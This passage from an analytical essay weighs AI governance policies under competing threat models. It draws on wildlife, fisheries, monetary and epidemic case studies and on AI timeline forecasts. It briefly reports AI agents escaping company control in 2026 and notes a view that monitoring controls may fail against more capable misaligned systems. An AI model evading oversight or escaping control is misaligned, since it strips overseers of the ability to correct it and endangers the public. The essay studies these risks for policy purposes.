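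Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that combining policies from two conflicting views of AI often won't work, because defences against one risk can make another worse. Their main example is *nonproliferation*, which means limiting how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. It includes export controls on chips, licences for building or distributing powerful AI, and bans on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. These measures might help contain a superintelligence, but they would also concentrate the market in a few companies, and a flaw in one company's model could then affect every product built on it. Releasing more open-weight models would reduce that dependence but make an uncontrollable AI harder to contain.

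They also doubt that governments could enforce nonproliferation. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. A leak of one model's weights could undo years of restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong, whatever the cause. They sort the policies into four groups. One strengthens institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. Another builds the knowledge and skills that later policies will need, for example through research, transparency rules and technical experts in government. A third provides direct protections such as early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. They call these three groups "no regret" because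 the policies would help however AI develops. But the policies can still have regret in the decision theorist's sense, because they cost money that a government would sometimes have been better off saving. In the invented example, response capacity has a regret of 10 even if progress is slow.

The remaining group includes open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one. These policies would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. Unlike the rest of their programme, this advice is not robust, because it depends on their own view being more likely to be right. It also depends on changing course in time, although nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

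They restated the argument in 2026, partly in answer to Thompson, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable, they write, because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that restrictions would delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. Resilience measures can work at later steps instead. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon with an AI's help still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. In cybersecurity, freely available automated tools have for years found software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have made good use of them.

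Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the transition may be rough, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences, and that restricting access might help in the short run. A few months' delay could be valuable if defenders used it to fix the flaws a new model could find. Their estimate therefore supports spending on resilience more strongly than it supports having no restrictions.

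The AI Futures Project rejects much of the dilemma. It says that few if any safety groups want to ban open models while leaving the large companies alone. Most real proposals restrict companies or involve treaties between countries, and the group argues that these reduce both the concentration of power and the danger of losing control. It also doubts that spreading a technology widely makes governments better at responding to surprises. For example, a government could more easily tighten sanctions on terrorists quickly with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

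The deeper disagreement is about whether defences will keep working as AI improves. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and similar controls are useful while AI is close to human ability, and thinks they could give people time to find better solutions. But it expects them to fail against much more capable systems that don't share human goals. Narayanan and Kapoor revisited the subject in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped control in 2026. They say their views on safety have changed, but they remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability if companies and governments invest enough in it.

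This is a dispute about the costs in the planner's table as well as the probabilities. The invented example assumed that response capacity would cut the cost of a fast future from 100 to 30. If it failed completely, the government would bear 100 in damage plus 10 for the capacity. If failure and success were equally likely, the average cost in a fast future would be 70, and the plan's expected cost at a 30 percent chance of fast progress would rise from 16 to 28. That is still slightly lower than 30 for no action and 31 for strict limits. If failure were more than about 58 percent likely, response capacity would no longer be the best plan. Pooling forecasts of how fast AI will progress doesn't show how likely the defences are to fail, so planners also need evidence on how well the defences work.

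Both sides do agree on several policies. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, supports independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection, technical expertise in government, and a requirement that leading AI developers disclose their safety measures. Both sides also agree that AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that governments should watch for rapid AI progress taking place in secret. These policies are candidates for a robust plan because people with incompatible models expect them to help.

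The agreement covers only what both sides would do now, and they still disagree about whether anything stronger will be needed later. The statement grew out of a workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. If the two models make similar predictions for the next few years, observations in those years will do little to show which is right, and triggers will be hard to design.

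According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the US federal government had taken no concrete steps even on measures both sides supported, such as transparency and auditing. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. A planner comparing the two approaches should therefore account for the chance that a government will never carry out the plan that seems best in theory.

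## Do plans tested against several models turn out better?

Planners rarely find out how the plans they rejected would have turned out, so there is much less evidence that using several models improves decisions than that it improves forecasts. The best evidence comes from people who repeatedly make the same kind of decision, such as setting the length of a hunting season or a fleet's catch limit. Even they can usually compare their choice with a single-model plan only in a simulation.

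### Mallards: four models and a yearly count

The US Fish and Wildlife Service sets the limits within which states allow duck hunting. Biologists have long disagreed about how hunting affects mallards, which make up a large part of the American duck harvest. If hunting deaths are *additive*, they add to the ducks' other losses and shrink the population. If they are *compensatory*, fewer of the remaining ducks die of other causes, so moderate hunting has little effect on the population. They have also disagreed about *density dependence*, or how much breeding success falls as ducks become more numerous.

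Two answers to each of the two questions give four models. In 1995 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service weighted them equally and began a programme called adaptive harvest management. Each year, according to the agency's report for the 2022 season, it sets the hunting season and each model predicts the next spring's duck population. Crews then count the ducks from the air, and the agency raises the weights of the models whose predictions were close to the count and lowers the weights of the others.

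The reweighting works as in Bayesian model averaging, so each model's weight rises or falls with the likelihood of the count under that model. If N is the count, Pᵢ is the prediction of model i and s is the typical gap between a correct model's prediction and the count, then in a simple version that likelihood is proportional to

Lᵢ = exp[−(N − Pᵢ)² / (2s²)]

The table works through one year with invented predictions, a count of 8.4 million and an s of 0.8 million.

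| Model | Weight before | Prediction (millions) | Lᵢ | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, weak density dependence | 25% | 8.4 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Compensatory, weak density dependence | 25% | 8.8 | 0.88 | 26% |
| Additive, strong density dependence | 25% | 7.6 | 0.61 | 18% |
| Compensatory, strong density dependence | 25% | 8.0 | 0.88 | 26% |

This one count raises the total weight on weak density dependence from 50 to 56 percent and lowers the total weight on additive deaths from 50 to 48 percent.

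The agency then uses the weights to choose the next season, which can be closed, restrictive, moderate or liberal. In the states along the Mississippi, a restrictive season lasts 30 days with a limit of three ducks a day, and a liberal one lasts 60 days with a limit of six. The agency expects hunters to take about 5.5 percent of adult male mallards in a restrictive season and 11 percent in a liberal one. For every combination of duck numbers, breeding ponds and weights, a computer works out which season gives the largest total harvest over the long run, averaged over the models by weight. Because the objective covers the long run, it rules out hunting the ducks to extinction.

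By 2006, the weight on weak density dependence had reached 91 percent, but the evidence on additive deaths was still inconclusive (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2006). After the 2019 count, the weight on weak density dependence was over 99 percent, while additive deaths had a weight of 72 percent and compensatory deaths 28 percent.

Those are the last weights of this kind. The pandemic stopped the main survey in 2020 and 2021, and the agency then replaced the four mallard models with a single one. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management Hunting Season Report 2024* describes the new model. Each year, the agency uses new data to re-estimate the effect of hunting on survival and the strength of density dependence, so the model can represent partial compensation as well as the two extremes. The agency could merge the old models this way because they differed in degree.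 Two threat models based on different causes of harm would be harder to merge.

Twenty-four years of counts nearly settled one dispute but left the other, between the additive and compensatory models, open at odds of less than three to one. This is probably because the agency has chosen the liberal season for these mallards every year since 1998. The two models differ on what would happen if hunting pressure changed, and it barely changed, so the agency learned little about the effects of its policy.

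The counts also showed that all four models had underpredicted the change in the population from 1998 to 1999. The agency took this as a hint that they all lacked some important factor, which reweighting could not add. The agency also warns that a model can predict well for reasons that have little to do with its biological assumptions.

It is hard to tell whether the programme left either the ducks or the hunters better off. The population the agency uses for these decisions rose from 8.8 million in 1995 to 11.9 million in 2016, then fell to 6.2 million by 2023. In 2026 surveyors counted 5.9 million mallards, 26 percent below the long-term average, according to HuntingLife, a hunting blog. Weather probably explains much of both the rise and the fall. Scott Boomer, who coordinates the programme's working group, told the Ducks Unlimited Podcast that its first 25 years had coincided with good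 habitat. In Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, biologists blame the decline on drought and lost wetlands rather than hunting, and expect another liberal season in 2027–28.

A regulator who had declared a liberal season every year since 1998 would have made the same choices. The record therefore shows no gain from weighting the models when choosing the season, although it might have shown one if the population had fallen far enough for the models to imply different seasons.

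The benefit people did observe was less political conflict. *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, a review of the first 20 years, credits the programme with reducing long-standing conflict over the rules, and also claims that each step in learning improved decisions. In the Harvest Management Working Group's *2022 Annual Meeting Report*, representatives of the Atlantic states note that regulators went two years without full surveys and faced no lawsuits. But the same report describes a bitter argument between regions over whether to redesign the system, and discusses ways to halve the cost of the monitoring it depends on. Agreeing in advance on how to use the models reduced the yearly disputes over the hunting season, but people still had to agree on the procedure.

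### Southern bluefin tuna: testing a rule before using it

In the 1990s, Australia, Japan and New Zealand disagreed about whether the heavily fished southern bluefin tuna was recovering. Their scientists drew different conclusions from much the same data, and the countries could not agree on a catch limit. In 1999 Australia and New Zealand took Japan to an international tribunal over its extra "experimental" fishing.

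The countries' joint body, the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), later adopted a rule that turns new data into a catch limit, so the countries no longer had to agree on one model and negotiate each new limit from its results. It adopted this rule in 2011 and its successor, the Cape Town Procedure, in 2019, after the survey flights that supplied data for the old rule had stopped.

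Scientists first build many models of the stock that fit past data reasonably well but differ on points such as how many fish die naturally and how quickly a small population grows. They then simulate decades of fishing in each model under each candidate rule, including errors in the data the rule would use. They adjust each rule until it meets the commission's target of a 50 percent chance that the stock's capacity to reproduce will exceed 30 percent of its unfished level by 2035. They also test the rules under worse assumptions, such as several poor years for young fish. Fisheries scientists call this process *management strategy evaluation*.

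The Cape Town Procedure uses genetic tagging to estimate the number of two-year-old fish, and a second genetic method to infer the number of adults from how many closely related fish turn up in samples (CCSBT, 2025). It also uses catch rates from fishing boats.

A simplified example shows why such a rule can work even when nobody knows which model is right. A fish stock starts at 100 and, before fishing, grows by either 25 or 10 percent a year. One plan takes a fixed catch of 20 a year, which is sustainable only if the stock grows by 25 percent. The other plan takes 15 percent of each year's count.

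| Plan | Ten-year catch, fast growth | Stock left, fast growth | Ten-year catch, slow growth | Stock left, slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed catch of 20 | 200 | 266 | 146 | 0 |
| 15% of the count | 239 | 259 | 120 | 60 |

If growth is slow, the fixed catch wipes out the stock in the eighth year. Under the second plan the stock still shrinks, but the catch falls with it, which leaves time to lower the percentage. The second plan also catches more than the fixed plan if growth is fast. It does better because it responds to measurements of the stock. Simulations show in advance whether that response is strong enough under each model.

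Southern bluefin tuna has recovered well since the commission adopted its first rule. The total weight of fish aged ten or more rose from about 5 percent of its unfished level in 2011 to 23 percent in CCSBT's 2026 assessment. Reproductive capacity, the measure used in the target, rose from 23 percent in 2023 to 28 percent (range 21 to 37 percent) in 2026. The catch limit has risen from 20,647 tonnes a year for 2024–2026 to 23,647 tonnes for 2027–2029, the largest increase the rule allows.

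The stock's recovery was observed, but the rule's advantage over other plans appears only in simulations. The countries had already cut catches before 2011, partly because Japan had caught far more than its quota, and a stock often recovers when people fish it less, whatever procedure sets the limit. The rule more plausibly helped by keeping catch limits low long enough for the stock to recover, among countries that had previously failed to agree.

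The rule may even have been too cautious. CCSBT now expects to reach the target by 2028, seven years early, so the fleets could have caught more fish and still met it on time. Leaving those fish in the sea would be a planning error if only catches mattered. But they can still breed or be caught later, whereas the damage from catching too many might have taken decades to repair.

The commission also has a procedure for deciding when not to rely on its own rule. Each year, scientists check for what CSIRO (2025), Australia's science agency, calls exceptional circumstances, and the procedure includes guidelines for responding to them. In 2026, the previous year's catch rate was high enough to meet the definition. The scientists judged the risk to the stock to be low because the trend was favourable, and they left the new catch limit unchanged.

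### Interest rates: a rule that suits one model can fail in another

Economists have used similar simulations to study how a central bank should react to inflation. They find the rule that works best in one model of the economy, run it in other models, and measure the simulated planning error, which is how much worse the rule does than the best rule for each of those models.

A small invented example shows how large it can be. Let x be the gap between inflation and its target, and suppose the bank raises its interest rate by k times that gap. If b measures how strongly interest rates affect inflation, the next period's gap is

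next x = (1 − bk)x + a random shock

If shocks have a variance of 1, the variance of the gap settles at 1/[1 − (1 − bk)²], as long as bk is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each response overshoots by more than the last and inflation swings ever more widely. Suppose the bank dislikes swings in inflation and, one tenth as much, swings in interest rates. Its loss is then

(1 + 0.1k²) / [1 − (1 − bk)²]

In one model, policy is weak and b is 0.25. In the other, policy is strong and b is 1.

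| Rule | Loss if policy is weak | Loss if policy is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Best for weak policy, k = 2.15 | 1.86 | Grows without limit |
| Best for strong policy, k = 0.92 | 2.67 | 1.09 |
| Lowest average loss, k = 1.25 | 2.19 | 1.23 |

The compromise's loss is 18 percent higher than the best rule's if policy is weak and 13 percent higher if it is strong, but it avoids a disaster in one model and a loss 44 percent above the best in the other. Unlike the half-strength AI limits in the previous section's example, this moderate plan is a good one, because the loss rises slowly around each optimum and the bank can choose any value between them.

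*Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1999), the best-known study of this kind, tested interest-rate rules in four models of the US economy. Simple rules that changed the rate gradually, in response to current output and the past year's inflation, did well in all four. A rule of this type designed for one model came close to the best possible results in the others. Complicated rules did almost no better than simple ones in the model they were designed for, and typically did poorly in the others.

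But all four models assumed that people form rational expectations about the future, so a small rise in interest rates that everyone expects to continue has a large effect at once. *Robust monetary policy with competing reference models* (Levin and Williams, 2003) included a model where people look only at the past. Gradual rules designed for forward-looking people could do very badly in that model and even make the economy unstable. Some rules still did reasonably well in every model, but only if the central bank cared substantially about both output and inflation.

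So the first test had made the gradual rules look safer than they were, because none of its models could have revealed the rules' main weakness. Similarly, a planner who tests an AI policy against six scenarios that all assume cooperative companies does not learn how the policy would work if companies resisted it.

Later studies broadly agree that a rule tuned to one model can do poorly in others. *Surprising Comparative Properties of Monetary Models* (Taylor and Wieland, 2012) compared three models that predicted similar effects from an unexpected change in interest rates. Each model still had a different best rule, and those rules did poorly in the other models. Choosing a rule by its average performance across the models protected better against relying on the wrong one. *Complexity and Monetary Policy* (Orphanides and Wieland, 2013) reached a similar conclusion with eleven models of the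 euro area. All these gains come from simulations. No central bank has followed a rule chosen this way for long enough to show a gain in practice over a comparable bank that used one model.

### Outbreaks: agreement about what to do

Models that give very different forecasts of an epidemic's severity may still rank the responses in the same order. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea and colleagues (2023) tested this on the decision of when to reopen workplaces, which many American counties faced in 2020. They described a medium-sized county and asked modelling teams to compare four options over six months: opening fully at once, staying closed, or reopening at one of two points after the peak. The teams submitted results, discussed where they had understood the question differently, and then submitted again.

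The 17 models produced very different estimates of infections but ranked the options consistently. In the pooled results, up to half the population could catch the virus if workplaces opened fully, and keeping restrictions would cut the median number of infections by 82 percent. No intermediate option in the models avoided most infections without long closures.

A county with only one of these models would probably have ranked the options correctly, but it would not have known that the ranking held under other assumptions, or how much worse than its own forecast things could get. How bad things could get matters most to someone deciding how many hospital beds to keep free. The pooled projections later matched what happened in real counties of that size, which is evidence that the forecasts were accurate. But no one compared counties that used the group's results with counties that used a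 single model.

In an earlier study, *Essential information*, Li and colleagues (2017) ran 37 published models of the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa with five possible interventions. The predicted number of cases varied enormously, but most models favoured the same two measures, safer funerals and less transmission in the community. They calculated that knowing which assumptions were right would have allowed better choices that reduced cases by 11 percent. Of that benefit, 82 percent came from knowing the right model structure, and only 12 percent from knowing the number of cases, the subject of most of the public argument.

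AI planners could easily adopt this method. They could ask the people behind each threat model to rank the same five or six policies, then fund research on the disagreements that change the ranking. The method would work less well where the models predict different effects from the same policy, as they do for policies on open-weight AI models, because the rankings would then conflict.

### Team B: a rival model that made things worse

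In 1976 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) let outsiders write a rival to its yearly estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Critics had complained that the official estimates were too mild, with some reason, because the estimates from the 1960s had repeatedly been too low on how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. The outsiders formed three groups. One examined missile accuracy, another examined air defence, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims. The name "Team B" usually refers to this third group.

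In Team B's threat model, Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. Team B accused the official analysts of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about deterrence as Americans did. The analysts also expected a large build-up, but doubted that Soviet leaders could count on winning a war.

Much of Team B's estimate of Soviet weapons turned out to be wrong. Anne Hessing Cahn's 1993 article *Team B* reports that the team expected about 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, when there were 235. The team also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested that this might mean the Soviet Union had already deployed one. If analysts count missing evidence as support for a threat model, no observation can lead them to give it less weight.

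An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the official estimates from 1974 to 1986 had also consistently overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. Averaging the official view on weapons with an even more alarmed one would therefore have made it less accurate. A rival team that suspected the estimates were too high would have been more useful, but the critics who pressed for the exercise only wanted to check whether they were too low.

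The evidence about Soviet aims is less clear. Team B was right that Soviet officers planned seriously for fighting a nuclear war. But *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*, a 1995 study written for the Pentagon, concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness. Former Soviet officials interviewed for the study described leaders who feared nuclear war and felt deterred from starting one.

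Nobody can calculate how much planning error Team B caused. Opponents of arms control used its conclusions, and American military spending rose sharply in the following years, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and a change of president also contributed. The exercise was not designed to choose between specific weapons or treaties, and the two sides had not agreed on observations that would show who was right, so the government had no way to weigh the second opinion against the first.

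### What AI governance has in common with these cases

| Case | Does the decision repeat? | Do planners measure the outcome? | Is there a fixed list of options? | Evidence of better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallards | Every year | Yearly count | Yes | Less conflict, but the same season every year |
| Southern bluefin tuna | Every three years | Yes, but the stock responds slowly | Yes, a tested rule | Recovery observed, advantage of the rule simulated |
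| Interest rates | Several times a year | Yes, with a delay | Yes, simple rules | Simulated |
| Workplace reopening | Once in the study | In similar counties | Yes | Models agreed on the ranking |
| Team B | No | Only years later | No | None |

A government could easily list, say, five policies for advanced AI and ask every modeller to assess the same five. This would avoid one of Team B's faults.

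Some decisions recur, such as a regulator's review of new AI models before release or a ministry's yearly budget for an incident unit. Others happen once or are hard to undo, such as founding the unit, signing a treaty or allowing the release of an AI model that anyone can copy. For those decisions, a government can simulate its plan under several models, as the economists did, but it can't expect to learn by trial and error how much weight to give each one.

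Measurement is the weakest of the three. Governments could count reported incidents and track test scores, but they have no yearly measure of how close people came to losing control of an AI system. Even with good measurements, learning may be slow. The mallard programme needed 24 yearly counts to reach 72 percent on the question of hunting. If AI measurements arrived every quarter and each was as informative as a mallard count, reaching the same point would take six years.

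Under the tuna rule, managers also had time to correct mistakes, because the stock changes little between one catch limit and the next. AI regulators may not have that time. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 35-fold in the three years it takes to build the invented incident unit, and if it doubles every four months, it grows about 500-fold. Even in duck management, there is a long delay between measurement and action. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026) informs the rules for the 2027–28 season. An AI agency with a similar delay would be acting on measurements of systems several generations old, so it would need to prepare its responses before the measurements arrived.

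Release reviews are probably the closest match to the successful cases, since a regulator could choose each time between approval, approval with limits and refusal, and record any incidents that followed. It would still have a version of the mallard problem, because it would never learn what the limits achieve if it approved every model without them, and it could not observe the harm a refused model would have done.

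## How have forecasts of AI been combined, and how accurate were they?

AI forecasters have combined competing models since at least 2020, usually with weights they chose themselves. Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI or severe AI harm, so the evidence on accuracy comes from forecasts of test results, company revenue and other quantities that people could check within a year or two.

### Cotra's six anchors

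In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast *transformative AI*, software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody could afford it. Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so she used the human brain as a guide. *Grokking Bioanchors*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that this comparison has no single obvious interpretation, so Cotra used six, which she called *biological anchors*.

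| Anchor | Computation needed to train transformative AI | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | Enough to train a brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | The same, with feedback after weeks to years | 15% |
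| Genome | Enough to train a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | 10% |

The lifetime anchor has a median of about 10²⁸ operations and the evolution anchor about 10⁴¹, ten trillion times as many. If Cᵢ is the computation needed under anchor i, wᵢ is its weight, and Aₜ is the computation someone could afford in year t, counting better algorithms as extra computation, then

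P(affordable by year t) = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(Cᵢ ≤ Aₜ)

This is a linear pool, which suits anchors that can't all be right. The last row of the table adds nothing to the sum, so the forecast can't exceed 90 percent. The three neural network anchors have 65 percent of the weight, and Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* says they largely determine the combined result.

Cotra's pool gave about an 8 percent chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reran the calculation with inputs from the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. She kept Cotra's model, anchor weights and distribution of the computation needed, and changed only some of the other inputs. The chances fell to about 3, 20 and 61 percent, and the median moved thirty years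 later, from about 2050 to about 2080. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median earlier, to 2040.

Cotra's largest known error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which had little to do with the weights. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a reading of an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, calls her report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s and praises it for anticipating how far scaling would go. According to Alexander, as quoted by a reader in the comments on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, and he puts the actual rate at 200 percent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243, so the model's estimate of usable computation would be about 65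 times too low.

Her figure for algorithms came mainly from one paper on an image-recognition task that was already easy, where progress was slower than at the frontier. Reweighting the six anchors would not have corrected it, because they differed only in their values for another quantity. Alexander adds that several smaller errors also made her forecast too slow. If he is right, the superforecasters' inputs made it even less accurate.

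### Panels and Metaculus

Expert panels usually combine forecasts from people instead of models. The 2022 tournament had 169 forecasters, who discussed each question in teams for four months. The institute then took separate medians for superforecasters and experts. The median superforecaster expected an "advanced AI" by 2060, and the median expert expected one by 2046. To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn a classic video game quickly.

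Discussion brought the superforecasters' estimates closer together, but not the AI specialists'. On that question, the standard deviation fell by 38 percent among superforecasters during the tournament and rose by 35 percent among specialists. Only nine specialists answered, so one or two people could account for the rise.

Taking a median also doesn't make the answers consistent. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median 3.8 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, but a median 3 percent chance that it would do so before 2100. The chance for 2100 can't be lower, because the longer period includes the shorter one. If every forecaster had answered consistently, the median for 2100 couldn't have been lower either. Hadshar also found that the dates forecasters gave for AGI when asked directly were later than the dates researchers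 inferred from answers to other questions.

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and revise at any time, and for yes-or-no questions the site takes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. This keeps the median current but also lets a burst of news move it quickly. When the 2022 tournament closed, Metaculus had a median of 2028 for a weak version of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. The tournament's definition fell between the two in difficulty, so the superforecasters' 2060 was at least twenty years later than the date Metaculus users would presumably have given for it.

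The results of large surveys can change almost as suddenly. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart, and their median date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. A year of new evidence can hardly justify changes this large unless the researchers were very uncertain to begin with.

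### The AI Futures Project's three anchors

The AI Futures Project's current model has the same basic design as Cotra's. Its unknown is how much *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an AI company needs to build an Automated Coder. An Automated Coder is a system the company would keep even if that meant losing all its software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate this compute requirement in three ways.

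The oldest method extrapolates the time horizon and requires guessing how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to complete. The second uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The third uses revenue. The group fits the leading company's revenue to the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single score combining results from many tests, and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it reaches the milestone. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points of the index, or roughly every year. The forecasters expect this growth to slow, so they set the current rate at a factor of five to seven per year.

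They give uplift the most weight, because it is clearer what value an Automated Coder would imply. A simplified version of that method fits on one line. If U is today's uplift, V is the uplift at the milestone, and U − 1 doubles every d months, the milestone arrives after

d × log₂[(V − 1)/(U − 1)] months

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. These estimates put the milestone 21 months after August 2026. The table shows the results for other values the group discusses, with the uplift at the milestone kept at 20.

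| Uplift today | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months (adjusted staff surveys) | November 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 months (Kokotajlo) | May 2028 |
| 1.2 (top of the range in a METR study) | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 (bottom of that range) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

METR thinks its study understated uplift, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The staff surveys have the opposite problem and are a weak basis for estimating a growth rate. They show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is the median for thirty of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. Some of the apparent growth may come from comparing two kinds of average.

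Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines the resulting distributions in a linear pool. All three methods gave similar dates, which AI Futures Project took as somewhat encouraging and Kokotajlo as a reason for more confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods use the same projections of computing power and algorithms, and the same three people chose the inputs. They tried not to look at the results before choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simplified uplift model before he set his uplift parameters, and the group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

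The forecasters then used their own judgement to adjust the pooled result. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier. Lifland moved his later to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. He had also chosen a later date than the group's 2025 model, whose median for a similar milestone was December 2028, and in August he thought his own estimate of 2030 looked closer to the truth. Brendan Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident and cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent.

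Three months later, this combination of models and judgement appeared to have badly underestimated the speed-up due to AI. METR had attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, and Lifland and colleagues converted its estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. The underestimate is less clear if METR's estimate is too high. The same conversion gives a speed-up of about 1.2-fold at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4-fold at the top.

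They responded with new models that used a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would replace a company's researchers as well as its engineers.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
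| Growth in uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The method in the first row has the weakest basis. It discards at least 96 percent of the model's runs and bases its forecast on the few that match one new observation. This would be ordinary Bayesian updating if the model's structure were right, but the observation is also evidence that the structure is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

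### One data series, many forecasts

Most current forecasts use METR's time horizons, and forecasters can draw very different trends from them. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR fitted trends to the horizon at a 50 percent success rate over several periods. Its table lists the latest model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. The last two columns below show how long each trend would take to go from 320 minutes to a month of skilled work (167 hours) and to a year (2,000 hours).

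| Trend | Doubling time | One month of work | One year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted from 2019 | 196 days | 2.7 years | 4.6 years |
| Fitted from 2023 | 131 days | 1.8 years | 3.1 years |
| Fitted from 2024 | 89 days | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Later readings | About 4 months | 1.7 years | 2.9 years |

In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both published estimates of about four months for the doubling time of AI task horizons, although the institute's was for the horizon at 80 percent success. The AI Futures Project cut its estimates from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 in its spring update. A forecaster who fits the trend from 2019 expects year-long tasks two and a half years later than one who fits it from 2024, though both use the same measurements. Starting in 2019 makes the fit less sensitive to a few unusual models, but a fit from 2024 would show a real change of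 pace sooner.

Forecasters also have to decide what horizon a capability requires. The same spring update lowered the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. People also disagree about whether the trend is exponential or faster than exponential, and over a few years this can affect the forecast more than the doubling time does.

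METR has warned that its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, because its suite has too few tasks that long. It could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon was at least 16 hours. In March 2026 it corrected a modelling choice, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent reduction equals about a month of progress at the fastest rate in the table, a much smaller effect than that of the choice of starting year.

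The choice of task may matter most. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will succeed half the time on some software tasks that take people years or even decades. These tasks need few new ideas, and their results are easy to check. At 90 percent reliability, the predicted task length falls to hours or days.

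By contrast, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* suggests that extrapolations of METR's series are too high. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI, Naam finds that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real work tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations give tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. He also reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply.

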